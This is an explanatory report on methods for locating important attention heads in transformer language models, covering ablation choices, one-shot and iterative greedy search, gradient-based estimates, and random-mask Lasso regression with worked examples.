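# Locating Important Attention Heads with Sparse Masks and Ablation

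## Attention heads, masks and what it means for a head to matter

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer contains attention heads, small units that run in parallel. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, but a particular ability, such as arithmetic, may depend on only a handful. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, look for that handful by switching heads off and measuring how much worse the model gets.

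The practice goes back to two papers on how many heads a model can do without. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed up to 20% of the heads in a translation model, and up to 40% of those in Google's language model BERT, with no noticeable loss in performance. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder of an English–Russian translation model, which lowered its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality out of 100, by 0.15 points. These results raise the question of which heads a model does need.

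### What a head computes

At every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model. The vector starts out as a representation of the token itself, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ makes two additions to the stream $h$:

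$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position by itself. Only the attention heads carry information from one position to another.

To compute its weights, a head forms a query vector $q_t$ from the stream at position $t$ and a key vector $k_s$ from the stream at each position $s$ up to and including $t$. It divides the dot products $q_t \cdot k_s$ by a constant and applies the softmax function to get weights $A_{t,s}$ that are positive and sum to one. The head also forms a value vector $v_s$ at each position and takes the weighted average $r_t = \sum_s A_{t,s} v_s$. It then multiplies $r_t$ by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the stream at $t$. For example, if a text contains "Anna thanked Ben because she" and a head at "she" puts a weight of 0.9 on "Anna",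 the vector it adds at "she" comes mostly from what the stream held at "Anna". Later layers can then use that information at "she".

The usual program code hides how separate the heads are. It stacks the averages from all the heads of a layer into one long vector and multiplies that by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the result is the same as a sum with one term per head:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \dots$$

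Setting $r^i$ to zero therefore removes one term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged. This is called ablation, or knockout, which means replacing a head's output with a value that carries no information about the input, usually zero. The other heads in the same layer produce the same output as before, since they all read the same input. Heads in later layers read a changed stream, so the measured effect of an ablation includes any resulting changes in those layers. Models also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so removing one contribution changes the scale of the others. Barez and colleagues leave this step out of their equations because, for a fixed input, it mostly reweights the contributions.

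A head's output must be zeroed before the output matrix, while the heads are still separate. After the matrix, every entry of the layer's output can contain a contribution from every head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after the matrix. Huang scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a word-copying task using both methods. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their top fives had no head in common.

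Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. The label L16H21 means head 21 in layer 16. The largest model that Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* is Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 in total. In both models, small groups of heads share keys and values, but each head has its own queries, and so its own attention weights and its own term in the sum. It therefore still makes sense to count and remove heads individually.

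### Masks and importance

For a model with heads numbered 1 to $N$, a mask is a vector $m$ with one entry per head, where $m_j = 1$ switches head $j$ off and $m_j = 0$ leaves it on. Bair and colleagues use this convention, and so does *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which applies 200 masks to a model with 1,152 heads. Each mask switches off about 5% of the heads, or about 58. Michel and colleagues used the opposite convention, with 1 for on. Learned masks also use 1 for on, because their entries are gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the heads' outputs. A gate of 1 leaves a head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it.

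One run of the model under one mask over the whole test set is an evaluation, the unit in which researchers count the cost of a search. The importance of a head $h$ for a task is the accuracy of the intact model $M$ minus its accuracy with that head ablated:

$$\Delta_h = \mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathrm{Acc}(M \setminus \{h\})$$

The same definition works for a set of heads. In one of Bair and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B solved 78.5% of the school math word problems in the GSM8K test. Without the head that came first in their search, it solved 50.4%, so that head's importance was 28.1 points. The loss an ablation causes on unrelated tasks is its collateral damage. There was none in this case, since the average score on four general benchmarks did not change. A head like this one is task-specific, meaning that removing it damages one task much more than unrelated tasks. A head is universal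 if removing it damages many unrelated tasks at once.

Importance can also be negative. Michel and colleagues found heads whose removal improved translation, and Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, call heads of this kind "interfering". An importance of zero is harder to interpret, because the score may miss the head's effect. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. It got 99.5% on the copying task, where losing a head could make the model much less confident without changing any answers. Huang instead ranked heads by the log-probability of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it), which still changes in both situations.

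### Necessary and sufficient

Heads are necessary for a behaviour if removing them breaks it, and sufficient if keeping only them preserves it. An accuracy drop after removing heads is evidence only about necessity. Heads can easily have one property without the other, as in an invented model with four heads that solves problems such as "7 + 5 =" and "7 − 5 =". Head A carries the first number to the last position and head B carries the second. Heads C and D both carry the sign, so the model needs only one of them. The MLPs do the calculation.

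| Heads left on | Heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | none | 100% |
| B, C, D | A | 0% |
| A, C, D | B | 0% |
| A, B, D | C | 100% |
| A, B, C | D | 100% |
| A, B | C, D | 50% |

Heads A and B are necessary but not sufficient, because without the sign the model can only guess whether to add or subtract. Adding either C or D makes the set sufficient. Heads C and D each have an importance of zero, although removing both lowers the score by 50 points. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the general problem that if two components do the same job, removing either one alone suggests that neither matters. Necessity and sufficiency are interesting only when the set of heads is small, because the whole set is trivially sufficient and removing it would break almost any behaviour.

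Real models also show a gap between necessity and sufficiency. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and knocked out most of the others, performance was poor, so they describe these heads as necessary but not sufficient. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, likewise treats a large performance drop only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) measured both properties in three models that answer questions about images, such as whether one object is left or right of another. They ranked the heads by their individual influence on the answer and then ablated them from the top down. In Ministral 3 3B, ablating 7 of 832 heads typically removed at least 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer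 over the incorrect one. In the other two models, this took 0.4% and 1.0% of the heads. When they instead kept only the top-ranked heads, they had to keep between 71% and 100% of all heads to preserve more than half of the original preference.

Stöhr and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across the model. This may be right, but their test does not quite establish it. A ranking by individual influence puts heads like C and D near the bottom, so a set drawn from the top can fail even where another small set would have worked. Nam and colleagues, who adjusted all the gates of a model together, report several sufficient sets with little overlap for the same task in Llama 3 models, like the two in the invented example. Those sets were not tiny either, as about a quarter of the gates stayed at least half open under pressure to close on tests of syntax and common sense.

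### Three meanings of "sparsity"

Researchers in this area use "sparsity" to mean different things. Bair and colleagues recommend trying sparsity values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, meaning the share of heads that one mask switches off. In Llama 3.1 8B, a value of 0.02 switches off about 20 heads and leaves about 1,000 running. The same paper's "sparsity assumption" is that only a few heads contribute much to any given task, which is a claim about the model and doesn't depend on the search settings.

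A learned mask is sparse if it keeps or selects few heads. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) adds a penalty on the sum of the gates to its training objective, and the weight of that penalty "controls sparsity". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead fixes the number of heads in advance, so each mask selects exactly $k$ heads, between 2.8% and 4.2% of the total in the three models it covers.

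"Sparse" can mean that a mask switches off few heads or that it keeps few. A random mask with a sparsity of 0.01 leaves 99% of the heads on, whereas a very sparse learned mask may leave almost none on. This report uses separate terms to avoid confusion. The *ablation fraction* is the share of heads that one mask switches off. The *support size* is the number of heads that truly matter for the behaviour, and the *sparsity assumption* is the assumption that this number is small. For a learned mask, it is enough to give the number of heads it keeps or selects.

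That number may not equal the support size. Nam and colleagues point out that a gate can end up open because the head matters or because closing it would have changed nothing. The support size also depends on which heads count as important. In the invented model, it is two if we count the heads whose removal alone does damage, three if we count the heads in the smallest sufficient set, and four if we count every head that carries useful information.

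### The size of the search

Suppose that the aim is to find the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B whose joint removal does the most damage to a task. The safe way would be to try every set of five. There are

$$\binom{1024}{5} = \frac{1024 \times 1023 \times 1022 \times 1021 \times 1020}{120} = 9{,}291{,}185{,}992{,}704$$

of them, about 9.3 trillion, and each needs its own evaluation. At one evaluation per second the job would take nearly 300,000 years, and a real evaluation means answering perhaps a hundred questions. Even the pairs number 523,776. Michel and colleagues had already dismissed a search through combinations as impractical in 2019, for models with fewer than 300 heads.

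So every workable method tries only a tiny sample of the possible masks. The simplest switches heads off one at a time and ranks them by the accuracy lost, which takes 1,024 evaluations in Llama 3.1 8B and misses pairs like C and D. Another method, which takes less compute, switches off random small groups and separates the individual effects with Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero. A third attaches a gate to every head and learns all the gates together by gradient descent, adjusting them step by step to reduce a chosen measure of error.

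## Removing a head and testing heads one at a time

Removing a head means replacing its term in the sum with another vector, which may be zero, and the choice of vector can change the head's measured importance severalfold.

### What to put in place of the output

Write $a_h(x)$ for the vector that head $h$ adds to the stream when the model reads prompt $x$. *Thinking Sparks!* splits it into two parts:

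$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta_h(x)$ is its output on the prompt $x$ minus that average. The table lists four replacements, where $X'$ is a prompt drawn at random from the reference set, independently of $x$.

| Ablation | Replacement for $a_h(x)$ | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
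| Zero | $0$ | the average and the deviation | nothing |
| Mean | $\mu_h = \mathbb{E}[a_h(X')]$ | the deviation | the average |
| Resample | $a_h(X') = \mu_h + \delta_h(X')$ | this prompt's deviation | the average, plus another prompt's deviation |
| Optimal | $a_h^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(M_h(X,a),\, M(X))]$ | the deviation | the constant that does the least damage |

In the last row, $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_h(X,a)$ is its prediction when head $h$ outputs the constant $a$, and the loss $L$ measures how far apart the two are.

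Suppose a head outputs 6 on addition problems and 4 on subtraction problems, and the two kinds are equally common. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, a value that later layers never received in training. Mean ablation replaces it with 5. Resampling replaces it with 6 or 4 at random, so on half of the problems the head signals the wrong operation. The optimal constant may be 5 or something else, depending on how later layers respond to values between 4 and 6.

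None of the four replacements depends on the prompt, so all of them delete the head's information about it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this total ablation and points out that a replacement can also do harm by "spoofing", or giving later layers false information. A resampled value can make a subtraction problem look like an addition problem, and a zero can put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Li and Janson want a head's measured importance to reflect only the deletion, as far as possible.

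They argue for the optimal constant by comparing expected losses. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the head outputs $a$ on every prompt. Zero ablation has loss $g(0)$ and mean ablation has loss $g(\mu_h)$. Resampling picks a new $a$ each time, independently of the prompt, so its loss is an average of values of $g$. Optimal ablation achieves the minimum of $g$, so none of the other losses can be lower. The optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do, so any extra loss from them must come from spoofing.

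There is no formula for the constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. For the median component (an attention head or an MLP), the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, so by this standard zero ablation typically overstates importance about ninefold. The loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling.

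Li and Janson also compared the methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on an edited copy of the prompt, here one with different names. The edited prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement is less likely to disrupt later layers, though it can leak information about the original. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was closest to counterfactual ablation's (a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation). But someone has to design the edited prompts for each task, and there may be no good way to do that for open-ended tasks.

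The usual objection to zero ablation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats, is that nothing makes zero a neutral value for a component. That is true, but ablation with the other constants can miss important heads. For example, a head might add the same vector on every arithmetic problem, as a signal to later layers that the text is arithmetic. If the reference set is arithmetic problems, mean ablation replaces that vector with an identical one, and optimal ablation can do the same. Both then give the head an importance of zero, even if the model could not do arithmetic without it. Zero ablation would find this head, and so would mean ablation with a reference set of general text, as long as the head adds something different there.

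### How much the replacement changes the results

Bair and colleagues removed the five heads that their search ranked highest for math in Llama 3.1 8B. The score on GSM8K fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation. On a separate arithmetic test the losses were 60.2 and 55.4 points, and the average on general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point with either method. The differences between the two methods are small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 6.8 and 5.9 points on GSM8K. Most of the damage therefore does not depend on setting the heads' outputs to zero. Removing five random heads caused a loss of only about 6 points.

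However, Bair and colleagues had found the five heads with zero ablation and used a different method only for the final removal. A search that used means from the start might have picked other heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) provides some evidence for this. On the same kind of sentences about two people, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by single ablation scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. The different scores show that the order of the heads changed with the replacement method.

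*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because mean ablation often separated groups of heads only weakly. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, mean ablation of five heads linked to reasoning lowered the score on American Mathematics Competitions problems from about 60 to about 50. Ablating five heads linked to the base model (the model before reasoning training) in the same way lowered it by about as much.

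The paper attributes this to the reference set. A mean works well when all prompts follow one template, so that the tenth token plays the same role in each. Solutions to competition problems vary in length and content, so at a given position one may be setting up an equation while another is checking an answer. The average over such texts is not what a head would normally add at that position. Replacing the outputs of any five heads with these averages may disturb the model about equally, whatever those heads do.

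This explanation is plausible, but weak separation is not necessarily a fault, because the two groups may matter about equally for these problems. In the paper's main experiment, which zeroed groups of roughly five to ten heads, the same model's score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the base-model heads. Zero ablation did separate the groups, but removing the heads that were supposed to matter less for reasoning lowered the score more.

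The choice of replacement value matters far more when a test replaces most of the model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares zeros, means and resampled values. When the test removed a chosen set of components, the three results agreed to within seven points. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, to test whether they were sufficient, the original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. A sufficiency figure therefore means little unless the report states which replacement was used.

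### Keeping the attention patterns fixed

Removing a head also changes what later heads attend to. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two ways of handling this. A full ablation runs the model once with the head's output set to zero, and every later computation can change. A pattern-preserving ablation first runs the intact model and saves every head's attention weights, then runs the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to use their saved weights. Later heads then attend to the same positions as before, but the value vectors they read no longer include the removed head's contribution.

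Full ablation and pattern-preserving ablation can give opposite results for the same head. Suppose that a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later comes to "Ada" again. An induction head, which continues repeated sequences, attends to "Lovelace" and makes it the likely next word. It can find that position because a head in an earlier layer has copied "Ada" into the stream there. If the earlier head is fully ablated, the induction head can't find the position and the prediction gets worse. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head uses its saved attention weights, which still point to "Lovelace", so the earlier head appears to do almost nothing.

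Fixing the attention patterns simplifies the mathematics. In a model with attention heads but no MLPs, each head becomes a linear function once its attention pattern is fixed. Apart from a rescaling, the ablation then subtracts from the output every term that passes through the removed head. Adding MLPs makes the effect less simple. Olsson and colleagues note that removing a head can shift an MLP's input enough to disrupt the MLP, even if the head had no meaningful role.

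Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used fixed attention patterns to study how well language models predict human reading times. They zeroed one head's attention weights, which makes its output zero, and kept the original attention weights of all other heads. This works because the text is given in advance. On GSM8K, the model writes its own solution, so the saved attention weights no longer fit the text once the ablated model writes a different word. Full ablation is the natural choice there, and it also suits a search for every head that a task depends on.

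### One sweep or several

One-shot greedy search tests each head once:

1. Measure the accuracy of the intact model.
2. Switch off one head, measure the accuracy, and switch the head back on. Repeat for all $N$ heads.
3. Rank the heads by accuracy lost and take the top $k$.

Iterative greedy search selects only the top head from the first sweep and keeps it removed. It then tests each remaining head, selects the one whose removal now does the most damage, and repeats until it has $k$ heads. To find five heads in Llama 3.1 8B, one-shot search takes 1,024 evaluations, while iterative search takes about $N \times k = 5{,}120$, or exactly 5,110 because each sweep tests one fewer head.

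The extra sweeps help when the effect of one head depends on another. In this invented example, a search has to pick two of the heads P, Q and R:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 0 |
| P | 60% | 20 |
| Q | 62% | 18 |
| R | 75% | 5 |
| P, Q | 57% | 23 |
| P, R | 35% | 45 |

One-shot search picks P and Q, the two heads whose individual removal lowers the score most. But Q mostly supplies information to P, so once P is off, removing Q lowers the score by only 3 more points. R can partly replace P, so it becomes important when P is off. Iterative search detects this in its second sweep and picks P and R. However, it never tests Q and R together, and removing that pair could lower the score more than removing either of the other two pairs.

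In Bair and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, iterative search found the more damaging set of five heads on all four tasks:

| Task | Loss with one-shot greedy | Loss with iterative greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K) | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Swearing on request | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 |

The additional damage did not extend to general benchmarks, where the average fell by 1.3 points with the iterative set for math, against 2.4 with the one-shot set. Whether the gain is worth five times the compute depends on the task, since the gain was 3 points for code and nearly 28 for swearing.

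Both searches take more compute as models grow, because a larger model has more heads and each evaluation takes longer. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute for a full sweep scales with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model with ten times the parameters would need about 21 times as much. Random masks are meant to reduce this compute.

An irrelevant head can also look important in a sweep by chance. Suppose an evaluation has 100 questions and removing an irrelevant head changes six answers, each as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The probability that all six go from right to wrong is 1 in 64. Among 1,024 such heads, we would expect about 16 whose removal lowers the score by six points, and a head with a real effect of that size would be hard to tell apart from them. Iterative search runs this risk in every sweep.

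Huang guarded against it by choosing heads on one half of the copying prompts and testing them on the other half. The ranking of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the held-out prompts, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 1,000 more from the same layers as the top five. Their average losses were 0.029 and 0.051, respectively, and no set matched the top five.

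The five heads affect copying, but they may not be specific to it. Huang compared their effect on copying with their effect on addition problems. The difference was only somewhat larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and it was even weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

In 2019, Michel and colleagues removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of their translation model, one at a time. Only 8 removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and half of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points from a score of 36.05. Removing several heads together could do much more damage. Keeping only the single best head in a layer had little effect for most layers, but doing so in the last layer connecting the decoder to the encoder lowered the score by 13.56 points. To find out how many heads they could remove in total, Michel and colleagues used gradients to decide the order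 of removal.

### Estimating every ablation from one gradient

Give each head a gate $\xi_h$, which ablation moves from 1 to 0. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gate measures how fast the loss changes as the gate starts to move, and a straight line with that slope gives an estimate for the whole step:

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 1) \;\approx\; -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} \;=\; -\,a_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_h(x)}$$

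A backward pass, as used in training, computes these derivatives for all heads at once, so one forward and one backward pass per prompt replace 1,024 separate runs of Llama 3.1 8B. If a head's output is replaced with something other than zero, the formula uses the new output minus the old one in place of $-a_h(x)$.

Michel and colleagues' importance score is the average size of this estimate, regardless of sign:

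$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| a_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial a_h(x)} \right|$$

The score $I_h$ uses absolute values so that examples where a head helps do not cancel examples where it hurts. Removing heads in order of this score, lowest first, was faster than using the measured single-head effects and preserved more of the model's performance. The absolute value is probably part of the reason this estimate preserved more performance than the measured effects it approximates. A head that helps with half of the sentences and hurts with the other half has a measured effect near zero but a high $I_h$, so it stays in the model.

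The linear estimate fails where the true response is curved. Suppose a later head chooses between two positions and scores the first 6 higher than the second. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.998, where the curve is almost flat. By the linear estimate, removing the entire difference would lower the weight by 0.015, but it would actually fall by 0.498, to 0.5. An earlier head that supplied the difference would therefore look unimportant. *AtP\** (2024) reports many such false negatives, especially for queries and keys, and reduces them by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the linear estimate only for what comes after it.

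Curvature can also make estimates too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) estimated the effects of replacing individual connections between components. The estimates matched the true effects only weakly ($R^2$ = 0.27) and were, on average, about twice as large as the true effects. The match also varies from model to model. For one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects (r = 0.089).

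Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the error in experiments that replaced outputs with those from an altered prompt. If $\delta$ is the change in a component's output, $\hat\Delta$ the linear estimate of its effect and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, the largest part of the error is usually $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. It comes mainly from the response of the rest of the network, so looking at the component alone does not reveal it. Zhang and Wang calculate the ratio

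$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

and trust the estimate when the ratio is small. When it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, and they add the missing term, which takes one more backward pass. A version that divides the change into five smaller steps reduced the error on Llama 3.1 8B by up to 82%.

Gradients also require a score that changes smoothly, such as the log-probability of a known answer. Accuracy doesn't work because a tiny change to a gate usually leaves every answer unchanged. For a task like GSM8K, a gradient can narrow 1,024 heads to a short list, but confirming the list still requires real ablations. Even a perfect estimate would only reproduce the results of the one-shot sweep, which misses heads that compensate for each other when one is removed.

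## Removing random groups of heads and separating their effects

If only a few heads matter for a task, nearly all of the 1,024 evaluations in a sweep of Llama 3.1 8B test heads that make little difference. Switching off 20 heads at once tests them all in one evaluation. If the score barely changes, probably none of them matters much. If it falls sharply, at least one of them does, and other masks that contain some of the same heads can show which.

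Bair and colleagues base their search on compressed sensing, a set of signal-processing methods that reconstruct a signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries, provided that most entries are zero. Here the signal is the list of 1,024 effects, one per head, and each masked run of the model is a measurement.

### From masks to a regression

The search has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ random masks and stack them as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, so that $\Phi_{ij} = 1$ where mask $i$ switches head $j$ off.
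2. Run the model under each mask on the same sample of the task, such as 100 GSM8K problems, and record the scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$.
3. Fit a linear model that gives each head $j$ a coefficient $x_j$, the change in the score when that head is off.
4. Take the $k$ heads with the most negative coefficients.

Bair and colleagues take five heads, after discarding any universal heads that the search returns. Their linear model is

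$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

where the intercept $\beta_0$ is the baseline score and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the sum of the separate effects fails to explain.

With 100 masks and 1,024 heads there are 100 equations for more than 1,000 unknowns. Ordinary least squares, which only minimises the error, has infinitely many perfect solutions in this situation. Lasso chooses among them by adding a penalty:

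$$(\hat\beta_0, \hat x) = \arg\min_{\beta_0,\,x} \; \frac{1}{2n} \left\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x) \right\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

The first term is half the mean squared difference between the measured and predicted scores. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so each point of effect assigned to a head adds $\lambda$ to the total, whether the head's effect is small or large. As a result, most coefficients end up at exactly zero. A penalty on the squares would add very little for tiny effects, so it would spread a loss over many heads. The intercept is not penalized.

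Bair and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and warn that higher values can turn every coefficient into zero, which leaves nothing to rank. The right value depends on the units of the score. Suppose there are 100 masks that each switch off 2% of the heads, and one head's set of masks does not resemble any other head's. If accuracy is in percent, that head gets a non-zero coefficient once the masks that contain it score about half a point better or worse than the rest. If accuracy is a fraction between 0 and 1, the same $\lambda$ requires a gap of 51 points, so even the most important math head would get a coefficient of zero. With accuracy in percent, the penalty is weaker and up to about 100 heads can keep non-zero coefficients, so the ranking in step 4 reduces the list to five.

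Besides sparsity, the method assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of removing several heads together is about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Bair and colleagues claim this only for the few heads that matter most to the task, and they treat interactions between heads as part of the noise. The coefficients also differ slightly from the importance scores of a one-at-a-time sweep, which removes each head from an intact model. The coefficient $x_j$ is the average effect of removing head $j$ from a model that already lacks about 2% of its heads.

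### A worked example

Suppose that a model with eight heads solves 80% of its problems. Removing head 3 costs 30 points, removing head 8 costs 12, and the other six heads do nothing, but the experimenter does not know this. Five masks switch each head off exactly twice:

| Mask | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
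| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 68% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 68% |

Mask 2 causes no loss, so heads 1, 4, 5 and 6 probably have no effect. Mask 5 removes only heads 6 and 8, so its 12-point loss must come from head 8. Head 8 also accounts for the whole loss under mask 3, so none of it comes from heads 2 and 7. The 30 points lost under mask 1 then come from head 3, and the result under mask 4 confirms this.

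This reasoning assumed that the four heads in mask 2 were not cancelling each other out, but the scores alone cannot rule that out. Suppose that removing head 1 or head 7 lowers the score by 10 points, removing head 2 or head 5 raises it by 10, and heads 3 and 8 have the same effects as before. All five scores would be the same. But the absolute effects in this version add up to 82 points, compared with 42 in the first. With the intercept fixed at 80, every other exact solution has a sum above 42, so the penalty picks the right answer.

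Lasso also shrinks the estimated effects slightly. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the coefficients are −29 for head 3, −11 for head 8 and zero for the rest. Moving both effects one point towards zero reduces the penalty by 0.8 and increases the error by only 0.4. Lasso coefficients are therefore better for ranking heads than for estimating how much each one matters, and the true size of the loss has to be measured with a final ablation.

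Five masks are not enough to distinguish every possible pair of heads. Suppose removing either head 2 or head 5 alone lowers the score by 10 points. The score then drops by 10 points under masks 1 to 4 and doesn't drop under mask 5. Heads 1 and 7 would produce the same drops and the same penalty if they had those effects instead. More masks would separate the two cases.

### How many masks the theory asks for

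In compressed sensing, recovering a sparse linear signal takes on the order of $k \log(N/k)$ measurements. With five important heads among 1,024, this is $5 \times \ln(204.8) \approx 27$. The logarithm appears because the measurements have to single out one of $\binom{N}{k}$ possible sets. Here there are about 9.3 trillion sets, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 30. Doubling the number of heads therefore adds only 3 or 4 to the estimate of 27 masks, while it doubles the compute needed for a sweep.

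"Of order" leaves out a constant factor. Chaabouni and Gamarnik (2025), in *The Price of Sparsity*, give a sharper threshold for the Lasso, $2k \log(N-k)$, which is about 69 here. The 100 masks that Bair and colleagues used for GSM8K seem comfortably above it. However, the threshold holds in the limit of very large problems, and it applies to dense measurements, where each measurement combines every entry of the signal, each multiplied by its own random number.

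A mask that switches off 2% of the heads is very sparse. On average it contains 0.1 of the five important heads, and about 90% of such masks contain none. In *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008) show that the effect of making measurements sparser depends on the ablation fraction times the support size, which is 0.1 here. If this product is large, sparse measurements are about as good as dense ones. If it stays constant as the problem grows, they are somewhat worse. If it shrinks towards zero fast enough, the number of measurements needed rises dramatically, whatever the decoding method. Chaabouni and Gamarnik prove that close to the theoretical minimum number of measurements is enough, but only when the product is large, so their result does not cover these masks.

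By a rough count, sparse masks greatly increase the number of measurements needed. If the five heads had equal effects and there were no noise, a score would depend only on how many of the five were off. That number is nearly always zero, so a score would carry an average of only 0.48 bits of information. Picking one set out of 9.3 trillion takes 43 bits, so even a perfect decoder would need about 90 masks. If the model could lose half of its heads and still function normally, each score would carry 2.2 bits and the minimum would be 20 masks. Unequal effects make the scores somewhat more informative, but noise makes them less so.

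The theorems assume that noise is independent of the measurements, but in a search for heads the noise is large and includes the small effects of all the other heads in the mask. When Bair and colleagues removed five random heads, the average loss of about 6 points on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 5.8. If such losses add up, a mask with 20 random heads would lose about 24 points, with a standard deviation of about 12. The fit can absorb the average into the intercept, but not the variation, which is over 40% of the 28-point effect of the top math head.

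Some heads may also be impossible to tell apart. With 100 masks and an ablation fraction of 2%, each head is off in about two masks. There are only 4,950 possible pairs of masks, so if the pairs are random, about one in five of the 1,024 heads has exactly the same pair as another head. No regression can separate the effects of two such heads, so it may attribute part of an important head's effect to an irrelevant one.

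The theory is therefore a reason to try far fewer than 1,024 masks, but it doesn't guarantee that 100 will be enough. Bair and colleagues say that the theory motivates their approach only informally.

### Independent and balanced masks

The simplest way to draw masks is to turn each head off in each mask independently, with a fixed probability. Bair and colleagues call this Bernoulli sampling. Its weakness is that, by chance, some heads are off much more often than others. With 100 masks and a probability of 2%, the chance that a given head is never off is $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. For Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves the search with no information on about 136 heads. If one of them is the most important head for the task, the search will miss it.

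Their alternative, stratified sampling, requires every head to be turned off in about the same number of masks. The masks are still random, but every head is tested.

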